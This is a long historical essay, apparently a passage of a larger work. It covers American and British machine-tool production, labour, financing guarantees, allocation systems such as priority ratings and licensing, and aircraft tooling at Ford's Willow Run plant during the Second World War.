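| 1942 | 1,540 | 7.7 |
| 1943 | about 1,300 (calculated) | about 6.5 |

The 1939 figure and the lower 1940 figure come from *Defense*, the weekly bulletin of the Office for Emergency Management. The National Machine Tool Builders' Association gave *Time* the higher 1940 figure and the $775 million for 1941. *Time*'s own figure of $840 million appeared in its article on the War Production Board's demands.

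Both totals for 1941 date from early 1942, so one or both may have been estimates. Forecasts had risen throughout the year, from $650 million in an early report in Time to a rate of $750 million in the official bulletin that spring. The totals may also cover slightly different machines, since some counts include only machines that cut metal and others add presses and hammers that form it. This cannot fully explain the gap, because forming machines normally added about a quarter to the value of cutting machines, which would have raised $775 million to about $970 million. The association's total is probably more reliable because it represented the builders. Shipments roughly quadrupled in two years on either figure.

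The total for 1942 comes from Swan Bergstrom, a vice-president of Cincinnati Milling who ran the government's metalworking equipment division in 1951 and 1952. He appears to have included forming machines. If the $200 million for 1939 leaves them out, the actual increase by 1942 was closer to sixfold than eightfold.

In December 1942 the War Production Board announced that machine tool production was fifteen times greater than in 1939, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942), a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper. But the board also said that unfilled orders of just over $1 billion would take nine months to complete, which implies production of about $1.3–1.4 billion a year, only around seven times the 1939 figure.

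Only a rough estimate is possible for 1943. Iron Age (1944), a metal-industry weekly, put American production at $4.4 billion for the six years ending in 1943, compared with $2.7 billion from 1900 to 1936. The six years begin with 1938, before the boom, and Time valued the machine tools that American industry needed in a normal year at $100 million to $150 million. If 1938 was such a year, subtracting it and the table's figures for 1939 to 1942 leaves about $1.3 billion for 1943, though any error in the other years carries over into this estimate. One would expect a modest fall after the peak of 1942.

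### Workers, subcontractors and pool orders in America

According to Time, American builders raised their payrolls from 43,000 to 110,000 workers between 1939 and 1941. Payrolls grew by a factor of about 2.6 and deliveries, also on Time's figures, by 4.2, so deliveries per worker rose by about 60 per cent. Inflation and a shift towards more expensive machines probably account for part of this. Subcontractors also did some of the work, and the payroll figure may leave out their employees. Longer hours presumably explain much of the rest.

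Monarch was the first American company to run two shifts to meet wartime needs, according to American Machinist, and Cincinnati set a company record of 1,000 machines in four weeks. But machine tool builders and other key industries ran out of skilled people when they tried to add a third and fourth shift. Builders could put beginners to work on drilling machines fairly quickly, but they needed skilled workers to scrape lathe beds. Time's *Kokomo's Count* reported that foremen and supervisors in many war plants were working 70 hours a week to keep them running.

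Well-known builders also contracted work to firms new to machine building, according to *1941* (2013), a reposted review of that year's mechanical engineering. This work supplemented the builders' own output. Bergstrom told the Senate committee that subcontractors made a little over 20 per cent of output in early 1952, a larger share than at the peak of 1942. Independent builders also switched to war work. Kingsbury, for example, stopped making toys and built machines for producing rifle bolts and shell casings.

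The government tried to remove the builders' financial risk with pool orders. A builder normally started work when a manufacturer ordered a particular machine. Under a pool order, the government promised to buy a number of machines of a given type before anyone knew which factories would get them, so the builder could start a large batch at once. If a munitions firm then bought one of the machines, the government no longer had to. The Defense Plant Corporation placed these orders during the war and paid part of the price in advance.

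The advance payments probably mattered more than the promise to buy, at least in 1940 and 1941, when most builders already had about a year's orders. Builders had money tied up in every unfinished machine. If a machine takes nine months to build and the builder spends evenly over that time, the average unfinished machine has absorbed half its value. At the 1939 rate of $200 million a year, the industry would have had about $75 million in half-built machines. By Pearl Harbor it was delivering $100 million a month, which would have raised that figure to about $450 million. The example ignores profit, and large builders had other sources of credit, but small family firms would have struggled to find six times as much working capital in two years.

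The promise to buy would have become more useful as the boom went on and builders had more reason to fear cancellations. It also let builders make one model in long runs. It is hard to say how much extra output the promise produced, because builders were also hiring, subcontracting and extending their factories. Giddings & Lewis, for example, greatly enlarged its main plant in Wisconsin at the government's request, according to American Machinist's *60 years of challenge and change*.

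Builders introduced new designs as well as making old, simple ones. In 1941 they brought out special lathes for shells, new gear-making machines and thread grinders, along with an unusually large number of standard machines. Designing a new machine took up the time of scarce engineers, but the machine could replace several ordinary lathes in a shell factory, so freezing every model would not necessarily have produced more munitions.

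### How Britain guaranteed its builders against loss

Within weeks of the outbreak of war, Britain addressed builders' fear of being left with unsold machines. The Machine Tool Control issued overriding orders, under which it promised to cover a builder's losses on machines it could not sell, up to an agreed number. The Treasury at first approved up to £1 million of production on these terms.

In June 1940, after the collapse of France, the Control wanted much more output but had too few staff to review every builder's programme. It therefore offered continuity agreements, which authorised a builder to make a given type of machine faster than its average rate over the previous few months and protected it against unsold stock. As the Control learned which machines factories needed, it replaced the continuity agreements with production agreements that specified the quantity of each type.

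Under these agreements, the government covered builders' losses on unsold machines but did not contract to buy them. A builder that made 100 lathes under a guarantee and sold 90 could claim its loss on the other ten, but it kept any ordinary profit or bore any ordinary loss on the 90. As long as every factory wanted lathes, the guarantees should have cost the government very little. In 1942 they covered machines worth more than £10 million, about 30 per cent of the year's output by value.

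The guarantees also made subcontracting easier. An established builder would hesitate to give its drawings to a firm that might become a competitor. Under the usual terms, the subcontractor promised not to make the machine after the war, and the main builder supplied drawings and technical help. The Control sometimes had to press reluctant firms but very rarely had to use its legal powers.

Many more firms began making machine tools. In 1935 the British industry had 123 factories, and the ten largest employed half its workers. By early 1942 more than 330 firms were working mainly on machine tools, and about 310 others were making complete machines as subcontractors. Many of the newcomers were textile machinery makers with spare capacity, some of which had built machine tools before. From 1936 several outside firms also began designing special machines for making guns and ammunition. Such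 firms eventually made a very large share of the ammunition machines, while the specialist machine tool builders had the harder task of making more of the complicated standard types.

Even with these newcomers, firms that had made machine tools before the war accounted for about three-quarters of peak output. Many of the new firms were very small, and subcontractors usually built the simpler machines.

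At the end of 1940 the Control thought existing firms were close to their limit. It planned six new government-owned factories, run by private companies, to supply a total of £2.5 million worth of machine tools. It dropped the scheme in April 1941 and relied on more subcontracting and on extending existing factories. This was probably the right decision, because the new factories would have needed machine tools themselves and would have had to take many of their skilled workers from existing builders. If the £2.5 million was a yearly figure, it equalled only about 7 per cent of what British builders produced in 1942.

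### Finding people to build British machines

The builders needed workers more than they needed buildings. The British figures show output and the workforce rising together:

| Year | Machines produced | Workforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1935 | 20,000–23,000 | 21,000 |
| 1939 | 37,000 | — |
| 1940 | 62,000 | — |
| 1941 | 80,927 | 44,300 (July) |
| 1942 | 95,788 | 65,700 (September) |
| 1943 | 76,208 | 68,600 (March) |
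| 1944 | 59,125 | 61,000 (February) |

A committee that studied 250 of the main firms at the end of 1940 found that 45 per cent of their workers were skilled, another 25 per cent were apprentices or boys, and only about 4 per cent were women. At the largest firm, 29 per cent were skilled and 16 per cent were women. It built machines in larger batches, which had allowed it to divide skilled jobs into simpler ones. Most builders made too many models in too small numbers to do this as thoroughly.

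The committee wanted builders to train more semi-skilled people, promote those they already had, and recruit more women, but it did not recommend reducing the number of skilled workers. By March 1943 there were 13,800 women in the industry, a fifth of the total. Of the 24,300 workers added since July 1941, about 10,000 were women. Part of the improvement came from firms new to the industry that already employed more women, while some older firms remained very conservative.

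The British industry made about one machine per worker in 1935 and roughly one and a half in 1942. The comparison is imperfect because the later figures cover only production workers and include subcontractors, while the 1935 figure covers everyone employed in the core industry. Still, much as in America between 1939 and 1941, most of the growth came from employing more people, and a smaller part from higher output per worker. Second shifts probably contributed only about a tenth of British output.

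Concentrating on fewer models came too late to explain much of the increase. The Control could not safely tell a firm to drop a model until it knew what the country needed, and it made most of its progress in the middle of the war. By the end of 1943 it had taken more than 100 makes of machine out of production, but output had peaked the year before. British builders were also late to copy types that the country had always imported. In December 1942 they were making only about 66 of these machines a month, although they planned to reach 250.

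### How few machines went back into tool building

Machine tools can make more machine tools, so an industry short of them could keep part of its output and use it to expand. In theory this might produce very fast growth, but British builders did remarkably little expansion of this kind with government help.

By the end of 1944 the government had issued just over 5,400 machine tools to British builders, mostly on rental terms. British builders made about 374,000 machines from 1940 to 1944. The share that went back into tool building was therefore:

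5,400 ÷ 374,000 = 1.4 per cent, or about one machine in 70.

The 5,400 machines that the builders received cost a little over £4 million, or about £740 each, while the average British machine of 1942 cost about £350. At that average price, the total output of the five years was worth about £130 million, so the builders' share was small by value too, at around 3 per cent. Some of the 5,400 may have come from America, in which case British builders kept even less of their own output.

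The calculation omits machines that some builders bought at their own expense, and plant added between 1936 and 1939, before the government scheme began. The largest omission is probably the equipment that newcomers already owned. When a textile-machinery firm started making shell lathes, its planers and boring machines became part of the tool-building industry without anyone issuing them. A full count of the machines added to tool building would be higher, but many of them would be old machines put to a new use.

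Small additions could still raise output considerably if they relieved a shortage at one stage of production. The government directed its help at types in heavy demand. It spent the most, more than £600,000, on plant for making automatics. British builders made about 59,000 more machines in 1942 than in 1939. If the issued machines accounted for even a tenth of that increase, they added about 5,900 machines that year, which is more than the number issued.

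Britain might have gained by keeping more machines for its machine tool builders early in the war, but only if the builders had people to run them. In April 1942, 40 per cent of firms still had no second shift, mainly because they could not find enough skilled and semi-skilled workers, so their machines stood idle at night. Another milling machine would have helped a firm short of milling capacity, but at many builders it would have stood idle too. Automatics received the most money, yet their output reached only about three times the 1935 level, while total British machine tool output rose more than fourfold. Automatics were hard to make, few outside firms could build them, and British builders had barely expanded production of them before the war.

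### The same shortage in 1951

The slump that builders had feared came after 1945. By 1944 the American government owned about 500,000 machine tools, according to Iron Age. The government later sold some 300,000 surplus machines at 15 cents on the dollar, and new production slumped for five years. When the Korean War began in June 1950, builders were shipping only about $25 million worth a month, a quarter of their rate at the time of Pearl Harbor even before adjusting for higher prices.

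Orders then flooded in, but Washington took more than a year to act. One official said machine tools were "no more important than pots & pans". Price controls made things worse. In January 1951 the government froze prices at those charged on goods shipped in the previous few weeks. Because a machine took six to twelve months to build, many of those shipments carried prices agreed before the Korean War. A builder that expanded would have had to pay 1951 wages while selling at early 1950 prices.

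In July 1951 the Office of Defense Mobilization ordered a coordinated programme, much of it familiar from the Second World War. The government placed pool orders worth more than $1 billion, gave builders priority for materials and deferred their workers' military service. Time's *Troubleshooter* reported that price rises of 12 per cent made expansion less risky. Builders subcontracted work to about 1,200 companies, most with 50 employees or fewer.

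This time the American government also gave the builders top priority, from August 1951, for machine tools to equip their own plants. The navy helped by releasing machines that it was not using. Time explained that the industry had to "lift itself by its bootstraps" by making its own tools before it could make anyone else's.

Officials also searched for machines that the government had sold or given away. A manufacturer in Florida told the Senate committee that his local high school had a war-surplus lathe in a shed, still in its crate, and would neither sell nor lease it. By mid-May 1952 a recovery programme had found 2,681 machines in schools and colleges but had assigned only 397 to defence contractors or the armed services. Builders were shipping far more new machines than that.

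Monthly shipments rose from about $48 million in July 1951 to about $86 million in January 1952, and the backlog fell from 23 months' work to 17. Bergstrom credited the government's programme, though he was both a machine tool executive and one of the officials running it. Shipments had already nearly doubled in the year before the July order and would probably have kept rising without it, but they then rose another 80 per cent in only six months.

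## How scarce machine tools were shared out

Even at the peak of 1942, machine-tool builders could not supply every war factory at once. If builders chose for themselves, they would fill orders as they arrived or favour their best customers, so a car maker might get a lathe before a gun factory did. The American and British governments gradually took over deciding who got each machine. Officials had to find out what each factory needed, rank those needs, assign each machine as the builder finished it and sometimes divert a finished machine from one customer to another. The British assigned machines for months before they had a usable list of their factories' needs.

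### How a ranking can leave a factory with an incomplete set

A factory orders from many builders, each with its own queue. A low-ranked factory may still get drilling machines within weeks because few others want them, while its order for gear grinders waits behind every higher-ranked order. It then has most of its machines but can't produce anything until the grinders arrive. Raising its rank would get them sooner but delay another factory's order.

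Officials can allocate machine tools better if they know what each factory already has. Suppose two factories each need ten gear grinders to make 100 engines a month, and the builder has only ten ready. Factory A ranks first because its engine is more urgent, but it can't use the grinders until its lathes arrive in six months. Factory B has everything else it needs and could start production as soon as it got them.

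| How officials assign the ten grinders | Engines a month from A, for now | Engines a month from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All to A, because it ranks first | 0 | 0 |
| Five to each | 0 | 50 |
| All to B, because they complete its set | 0 | 100 |

An official who knows only the ranking will send all ten machines to A and get no engines for six months. Sending them to B won't delay A, provided the builder can make ten more before A's lathes arrive.

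Long waits also made the order books less reliable. A firm that expected to wait a year could order the same machine from two builders and cancel whichever came second. Suppose 100 firms each want one machine and the builders together make ten a month, so the real queue is ten months long. If half the firms order twice, the books contain 150 orders, or 15 months' work, and the longer apparent wait gives the other firms a reason to order twice as well.

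### American ratings and preference lists

Mason Britton began working out priorities for machine tools in 1940 at the National Defense Advisory Commission, which had little authority of its own. It consisted of seven advisers who each answered directly to the President. The law did not provide for a chairman, so the secretary presided, according to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense* (1946).

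The Office of Production Management took over most of this work in January 1941. Edward Stettinius, a former chairman of US Steel, ran its Priorities Division. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Council of the Office of Production Management* (1946) summarises the rules that officials proposed that month. The Army and Navy Munitions Board would rank military orders, and Stettinius's staff would rank most others, including those from foreign governments. Officials were to issue a priority certificate, which would show how important a contract was, only after other ways of relieving a shortage had failed.

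Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted the civilians to rank all orders. The Secretary of War asked for time to consider, and in October 1941 the munitions board was still drawing up the list for machine tools. The Army and Navy, the largest customers, were therefore ranking their own orders. They probably knew best which weapons they needed first, but they had little reason to ask whether a contractor could manage with fewer machines.

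Stettinius also told builders to stop supplying civilian work from 2 March 1941, though Time noted that the order was officially only a "request". Until then, builders had been equipping car factories for new models as well as aircraft, tank and gun factories. In August the Office adopted a general regulation requiring contractors to accept defence orders.

A rating was a code of letters and numbers, with A-1-a at or near the top, that determined which order a builder filled first. It did not limit how much the holder could take. If top-rated orders filled a builder's capacity for a year, even a small order rated one step lower got no capacity that year, so every programme had a reason to seek a higher rating. For example, the Office and the War Department had led the President to expect 1,400 medium tanks by the end of 1941. In October, estimates of how many engines Continental Motors could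 make in the time left ranged from 650 to 1,000. The Office's governing council responded by recommending an A-1-a rating for everything the tanks needed.

As more programmes received the top priority grade, it became less useful to builders in deciding which orders to fill first. In its official history, the Manhattan District (1947), the army organisation that developed the atomic bomb, described a "gradual inflation of priorities" throughout the war.

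For machine tools, the munitions board also kept a master preference list of contractors. William Knudsen, who now headed the Office of Production Management, received a revised list in October 1941 and worried that it might leave out subcontractors. On 21 October the council agreed to add "the first and the second subcontractors", presumably a main contractor's suppliers and the firms that supplied those suppliers. Before this, a main contractor could get its machines while the firm making its gears had to wait. That may explain some cases in which a fully equipped aircraft maker had to wait for parts.

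Three weeks earlier Knudsen had told the council that in many cases contractors had sought machine tools when similar ones were already available to them. The council decided to ask each contractor to swear in an affidavit that it had no suitable machines and could not get the use of any. This was quick and cheap, but it relied on the word of the firm that wanted the machine. At about the same time, British officials were starting to send engineers to check in person.

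A law of 16 October 1941 also let the American government requisition tools and materials from their owners for defence. The army had drafted an order giving the munitions board the final decision on what to take, but the Office of Production Management wanted to make that decision itself.

The War Production Board took over in January 1942. Its list of *Priorities, Orders in Force* (1942) shows a separate series of "E" orders that regulated the distribution of equipment, including machine tools and cutting tools, while "P" orders gave manufacturers preference ratings for materials and parts. Ratings remained necessary even as the board moved towards detailed production schedules. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated methods distribution materials and fabricated parts* (1943) warned that scheduling without priorities would create an "expeditor's paradise", in which "the man with the loudest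 voice" won any dispute over deliveries. (An expediter's job was to chase late orders.)

Martin's bomber plant in Omaha, which had half its machine tools on the planned date, is probably the clearest American case of a plant with an incomplete set. A low place on the priority list may have caused the shortage, or the toolbuilders may not have finished the machines by then.

### Dividing American machines with Britain and the Soviet Union

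Foreign governments were buying from the same builders. From July 1940 American law let the President restrict machine tool exports, and exporters needed a licence. The Office of Production Management also cleared large foreign orders. When a Soviet military mission asked for a very large number of machine tools in August 1941, Knudsen told his colleagues that the orders would affect the American bomber programme. He refused to clear them until he had explained this to the White House and received definite instructions.

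By 21 October the Soviet Union was asking for 1,200 machine tools a month, on top of a British request for 2,100. The council then limited foreign buyers to 25 per cent of total American machine tool production and 25 per cent of any one type.

A percentage left some machines for each group of buyers, which a rating did not guarantee. Applying it to each type of machine also stopped foreign buyers from taking most of the output of a scarce type while staying within their overall share. Together the two governments wanted 3,300 machines a month, which would have been within the overall limit if American builders were making at least 13,200. The limit on each type was probably tighter, since foreign buyers wanted many of the same high-output machines as American arms makers.

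Britain received about 24,000 American machine tools in 1942, or 2,000 a month, which was nearly the number it had been requesting, though the total does not show whether they were the right types.

American officials also questioned whether Britain needed so many American machine tools. In October 1941 American investigators visited British machine tool builders and found that many had no second shift and that most of the others used only a small part of their plant during theirs. The findings supported the view, already common in Washington, that Britain could ask for fewer tools if it used its own builders fully. The builders still lacked the skilled workers to do this.

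Shipping also limited Soviet orders. Knox had heard that the available ports and transport could handle no more than 15,000 tons a month from the United States. British imports in 1941 averaged roughly 2.4 tons a machine, so 1,200 machines would have weighed around 2,900 tons, about a fifth of one month's capacity. But the Soviet Union was also asking for aluminium and steel plate, which would have needed space too. According to Gropman, the United States eventually supplied the Soviet Union with thousands of machine tools.

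### Why Britain depended on American machines

Britain had bought American machine tools for making small arms since at least 1855, when it equipped its rifle factory at Enfield. By 1935 about a quarter of the machine tools going into British factories came from abroad. In peacetime, British demand for some of the imported types was tiny, and for a few types world demand barely justified more than one maker.

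British builders had little reason to compete. They did better by concentrating on types that sold steadily at home and abroad, and several leading builders also imported foreign machines and acted as agents for them. This arrangement worked well until every country wanted the same machines at once.

Imports more than doubled between 1939 and 1940:

| Year | Imports from all countries (tons) | Machines from the United States | American machines as a percentage of British output |
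| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1939 | 31,933 | 8,364 | 23 |
| 1940 | 72,261 | 33,111 | 53 |
| 1941 | 77,658 | 32,044 | 40 |
| 1942 | 41,296 | 24,023 | 25 |
| 1943 | 39,958 | 20,514 | 27 |
| 1944 | 16,895 | 8,416 | 14 |

The percentages understate how much Britain relied on imports in 1940 and 1941 because they compare numbers of machines, and officials usually left cheap bench machines out of the import count but included more of them in the British one. After allowing for this, American deliveries were close to half of British output or possibly more, so imports made up at least a third of total supply. The import count seems to have changed later, because between 1941 and 1942 the number of American machines fell by a quarter while the weight of all imports fell by nearly half.

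Britain depended far more on American machines for some types. British builders made 1,087 automatic lathes in 1942, while the United States had delivered 2,702 in its best year, about two and a half times as many. For turret lathes and vertical drilling machines, American deliveries in the best year were between two and three times British output in 1942. For gear-cutting and boring machines, the two were about equal. British builders made more than the United States delivered only in groups such as grinding and milling machines, and even in those groups some types came only from abroad.

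These comparisons make British supply look better than it was, because they set American deliveries, which usually peaked in 1940 or 1941, against British output in its best year. In 1940 a British factory that needed automatic lathes had even less chance of getting British ones than they suggest. A 1941 list named more than twenty types of machine for which Britain relied completely or almost completely on imports. Factories could sometimes use British machines instead, but these usually made parts much more slowly and needed more skilled workers.

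As France collapsed in June 1940, it assigned its American contracts to Britain, including orders for machine tools. These orders were valuable because builders had already started or at least scheduled the machines, while a new order might have taken a year or more. Standard lathes could be used almost anywhere, but French buyers had chosen the machines for French factories, so the more specialised ones may not have been what British factories lacked.

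Britain had a smaller windfall when its machine tool exports fell from 27,453 tons in 1939 to 11,397 in 1940, which left about 16,000 tons more for factories at home. The supply departments competed hard for machines that builders had made for foreign customers and could no longer send. But Britain could not stop exporting altogether, and by 1942 exports were back above 20,000 tons, partly because the Soviet Union and the Commonwealth also needed machines.

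### More than a year without figures

The Machine Tool Control had wide legal powers almost from the start. From October 1939 the Controller could issue directions to any firm about machine tools and their equipment. But he had very few people to work out what those directions should be. His headquarters had 33 staff in January 1940, compared with more than 650 in April 1943.

The Controller also had almost no information about demand. Order books were full, but nobody knew how much of the total each of the three supply departments needed, let alone how many grinders or milling machines. At first even the departments' representatives had only a limited idea of their own requirements. They met him in an Inter-Service Committee, usually at least every ten days, and argued over particular machines. If one programme was in serious trouble, he could arrange to divert a machine to it from another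 customer.

Ministers began to rank war production in the summer of 1940. In June, Arthur Greenwood, the minister who answered for the new Production Council, told Parliament that the council gave general directions on priorities in line with War Cabinet policy (Hansard, 1940). A priority direction then put the main kinds of production in order, but the Control still did not know what machines each factory lacked.

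In June 1940 the Control made its first determined attempt to get proper estimates from the departments. The first tentative figures, for 1941, arrived at the end of the year. They added up to about 90,000 machines, worth well over £80 million, and the departments soon revised them. The figures were of little use for planning production until the departments had broken them down by type and size.

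The departments' estimate was harder to meet in value than in number. British builders and American deliveries together provided about 113,000 machines in 1941, more than the departments had asked for. But the machines in the estimate averaged almost £900 each, while British machines made that year averaged about £500 at most. British output in 1941 was worth £41 million, only about half the value of the estimate, so the 32,000 American machines would have had to average more than £1,200 each to cover the rest. Many of the machines the departments received were cheap, when they needed a large number of expensive, productive ones.

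From December 1940, a firm needed a licence from the Control to buy a machine tool, and the Control directed it to a particular manufacturer. The Control introduced the scheme by circular and did not put it into a legal order until April 1943. It could also see from the applications which firms wanted which tools, so it had a picture of current orders for the first time.

By the end of 1941 the Control knew fairly well which types each builder was making and how many of each. It could then switch a builder from a type in falling demand to one that factories still lacked, and make the switch part of the agreement that protected the builder against unsold machines.

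### One request in 1942

In the summer of 1942, a firm making aircraft engine parts that wanted, say, eight more automatic lathes needed the Ministry of Aircraft Production to sponsor the scheme. The firm would normally be the nominal buyer, but the ministry would eventually pay for the machines.

The request went to the ministry's Director of Machine Tools, whose staff included a senior production officer for engines. They checked the type and quantity of lathes and added them to the ministry's list of current and future needs. If they approved the request, they sent it to the Machine Tool Control.

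If a firm asked for eight automatic lathes, for example, engineers at the Control checked whether these were the right machines, whether the firm needed all eight and whether it was running its existing ones for long enough. They could also object if another firm in the area had spare capacity, and might approve only five. Headquarters handled large schemes that the government was paying for, while regional staff handled small requests and private purchases.

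A licence allowed the firm to order the five lathes from a named supplier, but it did not entitle the firm to early delivery. The ministry's director had to make the case for that, and the Control weighed it against requests from the Admiralty and the Ministry of Supply. If the three could not agree, the Control could refer the dispute to ministers, though it very rarely had to. From June 1942 the Controller General answered to the new Minister of Production for sharing out machines and to the Minister of Supply for making and buying them. This split in responsibility seems to have worked smoothly.

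If a British builder made a suitable lathe, the Control could assign the firm five from that builder's coming output. If only an American lathe would do, the Ministry of Supply had to obtain the five from the United States, where they counted towards the foreign share of that type. They then had to cross the Atlantic.

Each check must have added some time. But builders were taking six to twelve months to make a machine, so a few weeks of paperwork was a relatively small delay if it meant the machine went to a factory that could use it at once. The checks were probably harder to justify for a cheap standard machine.

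### Poor information or too few machines?

Duplicate and unnecessary orders seem to have caused only a small part of the British shortage. In 1942 the Control rejected applications for 8,000 machines, or one machine rejected for every fifteen supplied by British builders and the United States. Licensing also discouraged some firms from applying, so it prevented more unnecessary orders than the rejections show. Even so, officials did not expect licensing alone to reduce total demand by much.

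If unnecessary orders had been as common in 1941, and all had been filled, buyers would have received about 7,500 machines they did not need. By coincidence, this is close to the 7,000 machines that the Ministry of Aircraft Production was still waiting for that August. Stopping those orders would have helped, but it would have cleared the ministry's arrears only if the unnecessary machines had been of the types it was missing. There is no comparable figure for the United States, where Knudsen's "numerous instances" could mean dozens of firms or thousands.

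Poor information probably did more damage by causing needed machines to go to the wrong factories. Lord Beaverbrook's unopened crates may have been an example. Until the end of 1940, the Control could respond to whichever department complained most convincingly, but it could not check which factory needed only one more grinder to complete its set of machines. Its new estimates could not help at once, because if a builder changed its programme in January 1941, factories would have benefited only between July 1941 and January 1942.

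Builders did not need detailed figures to make useful machines in 1940, because almost every type was so scarce that there was little danger of making too many. The Control told builders to make more of nearly everything.

For automatic lathes and other mainly imported types, the shortage of machines was clearly a larger problem than poor information. The Control had far better information in 1942 than in 1940, but British builders still made only 1,087 automatic lathes that year. Some types remained short until the end of the war, long after the Control had full details of who needed them.

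For standard lathes, drills and milling machines, the relative importance of information and output is less clear. The aircraft ministry's arrears fell substantially by December 1941, but either better information or the rise of about 30 per cent in British output that year could have reduced them. If every department had planned as far ahead in 1940 as the Admiralty did for torpedoes, fewer machines would have gone to factories that could not yet use them, but there would still have been too few.

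## How jigs, fixtures, dies and gauges were designed and made

A wing jig was useful only to a firm building that wing, whereas a lathe that the Machine Tool Control diverted from one factory could usually be used in another. Every new type of aircraft needed its own tooling, and much of the cost came before the first delivery. In *Airframe Production*, a 1946 paper reposted in 2019, Mensforth (2019) estimated that by the time the first production aircraft of a new British type flew, its makers had spent at least three times as much on toolmaking as on manufacture.

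Eric Mensforth, vice-chairman of Westland Aircraft, gave figures only for airframes, meaning aircraft without their engines, guns and instruments. An airframe had 5,000 to 10,000 parts that needed their own tooling, averaging at least two tools each. A tool could cost from £10 to about £3,000, averaging perhaps £25, while the tooling for one type of aircraft cost £1 million to £3 million. These figures are not quite consistent, because two tools for each of 10,000 parts would cost only £500,000 at £25 apiece. Probably many parts needed more than two tools, and several factories building the same aircraft each needed a set.

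### From the drawings to the first good part

Before the war, aircraft firms built in small batches from incomplete drawings. Many drawings gave no tolerances because skilled fitters already knew how closely the parts had to fit. When something did not fit, the workshop often altered the tool or template without updating the drawing. This worked until a second factory with inexperienced workers tried to build the same aircraft from the drawings.

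Completing the drawings could be a large job. One British heavy bomber took 346,000 hours of engineering work before its prototype first flew, and another 247,000 to finish the production drawings. A team of 120 people working 50 hours a week would have needed about 41 weeks to finish those drawings. Another heavy bomber needed only 50,000 hours for the same work. British firms generally had 100 to 130 draughtsmen, which Mensforth thought was too few. American design staffs grew to between 1,000 and 3,000 people.

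The curves of a wing or fuselage are hard to describe with ordinary dimensions, so draughtsmen drew the cross-sections at full size, a process called lofting. The Henry Ford's *Draftsmen Working in the Lofting Division for B-24 Assembly* (1942) shows them at large white tables holding layouts of a bomber's fuselage and wings. Firms learned to draw directly on sheet metal and copy the lines photographically to make templates. For a surface that curved in two directions, toolmakers could set up the templates as a skeleton, fill the gaps with plaster and smooth it. They then used the plaster shape to mould dies and drill jigs.

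Planners next divided the aircraft into assemblies and the work on each part into operations. A wing rib, for example, was a thin aluminium part shaped like the wing's cross-section, with a flange around its edge. A tool designer decided how to cut out the blank, drill it, bend the flange and check the shape. In a British factory, a high-speed router could cut several sheets at once by following a plywood template, and a worker could then drill the whole stack through a steel jig. A press with a thick rubber pad bent each blank over a wooden punch, so the toolmaker had to make only one half of the die. On fast aircraft, the finished rib had to be within about 0.010 inch of the correct outline.

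The ribs then went into an assembly jig, where workers riveted on the skin. The jig had to be stiff but leave room for people to reach the work. The points where a wing joined the fuselage and other parts could be 20 feet apart. Over that distance, an aluminium structure grows about 0.03 inch more than a steel jig when the workshop warms by 11°C, so the designer had to allow for some movement, often at the wing tip. Factories usually needed several copies of each large jig, and set them all from a rigid reference frame or with optical instruments that could detect an error of 0.010 inch at 50 feet.

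Toolmakers had to test tools together, because tools that were each accurate could still produce parts that did not fit. British firms learned early in the war to test the tools for a group of parts with the jig that would assemble them. American Machinist (1942) reported that at American makers of aircraft bolts and screws, a special department carefully measured some of the first parts from any new set of dies. Several firms tried to make full-sized rivet holes in both matching parts beforehand, but the holes often failed to line up because the metal varied and the sheets crept during riveting. Most firms then changed their method, drilling only one part in advance and using its holes to guide the drill through the other.

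A British aircraft usually took three to five years from the start of design to squadron service. Designing and building the prototype took one to two and a half of those years. A firm copying another's aircraft had to start at least five or six months behind the parent firm, presumably so that the parent could find most of the mistakes first.

### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Ford attempted the most ambitious version of this process when it agreed to make the B-24, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated Aircraft designed in San Diego. Ford's Charles Sorensen visited Consolidated's factory and proposed a plant that would build one bomber an hour. Ford built the plant at Willow Run, Michigan, and had to prepare tooling for a far larger programme than the one at its Dearborn aircraft-engine plant.

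The drawings covered only about 80 per cent of the aircraft, and many contradicted each other. Ford redrew the whole set, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that workers new to aircraft could follow. Strategos, a manufacturing consultancy, puts the number of initial drawings at 25,000, but this may be a count of the new set. When North American Aviation later received Ford's drawings for its own B-24 plant in Dallas, it reportedly found them unacceptable and redrew them again. Companies' preference for their own conventions probably explains some of the redrawing, but clearly not the need to draw the missing fifth of the aircraft.

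Ford divided the aircraft into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies, according to The Henry Ford's *Material Control Flow Chart, Ford Motor Company Willow Run Bomber Plant* (1944). Ford built huge fixtures that let workers machine a large assembly at many points at once. Mensforth mentions an unnamed American bomber that needed more than 13,000 press tools, so Willow Run very probably had thousands of dies.

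Aircraft makers generally shaped aluminium with dies of soft metal, which they thought were gentler on the sheet, but Ford used hard steel. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes this as Ford's most controversial production decision, but reports that the steel dies were more precise, lasted longer and did not damage the aluminium. Steel dies made sense for making thousands of identical bombers, but they were harder to replace. A toolmaker can melt down a zinc die and cast another fairly quickly, while a new steel die needs a lot of machining and hardening. The government kept changing the B-24, and each change could mean altering both the dies and the assembly line.

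By early 1943 critics were calling Ford's plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. Ford's managers blamed design changes for the trouble, and Truman told them he wanted finished bombers. *The Production Record* says Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought.

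Five plants made B-24s:

| Plant | Months to the fifth aircraft | Further months to the thousandth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consolidated, San Diego | 19 | 10 |
| Ford, Willow Run | 23 | 12 |
| North American, Dallas | 18 | 16 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth | 18 | 18 |
| Douglas, Tulsa | 23 | 20 |

Ford took longer than three of the other four plants to produce its fifth bomber, presumably counting from the decision to build at each plant, but it then increased output faster than any except Consolidated's original plant in San Diego. Tulsa took just as long as Ford, but it was waiting for Ford's kits, which contained about 80 per cent of a bomber's parts. Ford's record is consistent with elaborate tooling delaying the start and speeding up production afterwards. However, Ford was also opening a new plant and training a new workforce, and San Diego, where the aircraft was already familiar, did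 better at both stages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tooling.

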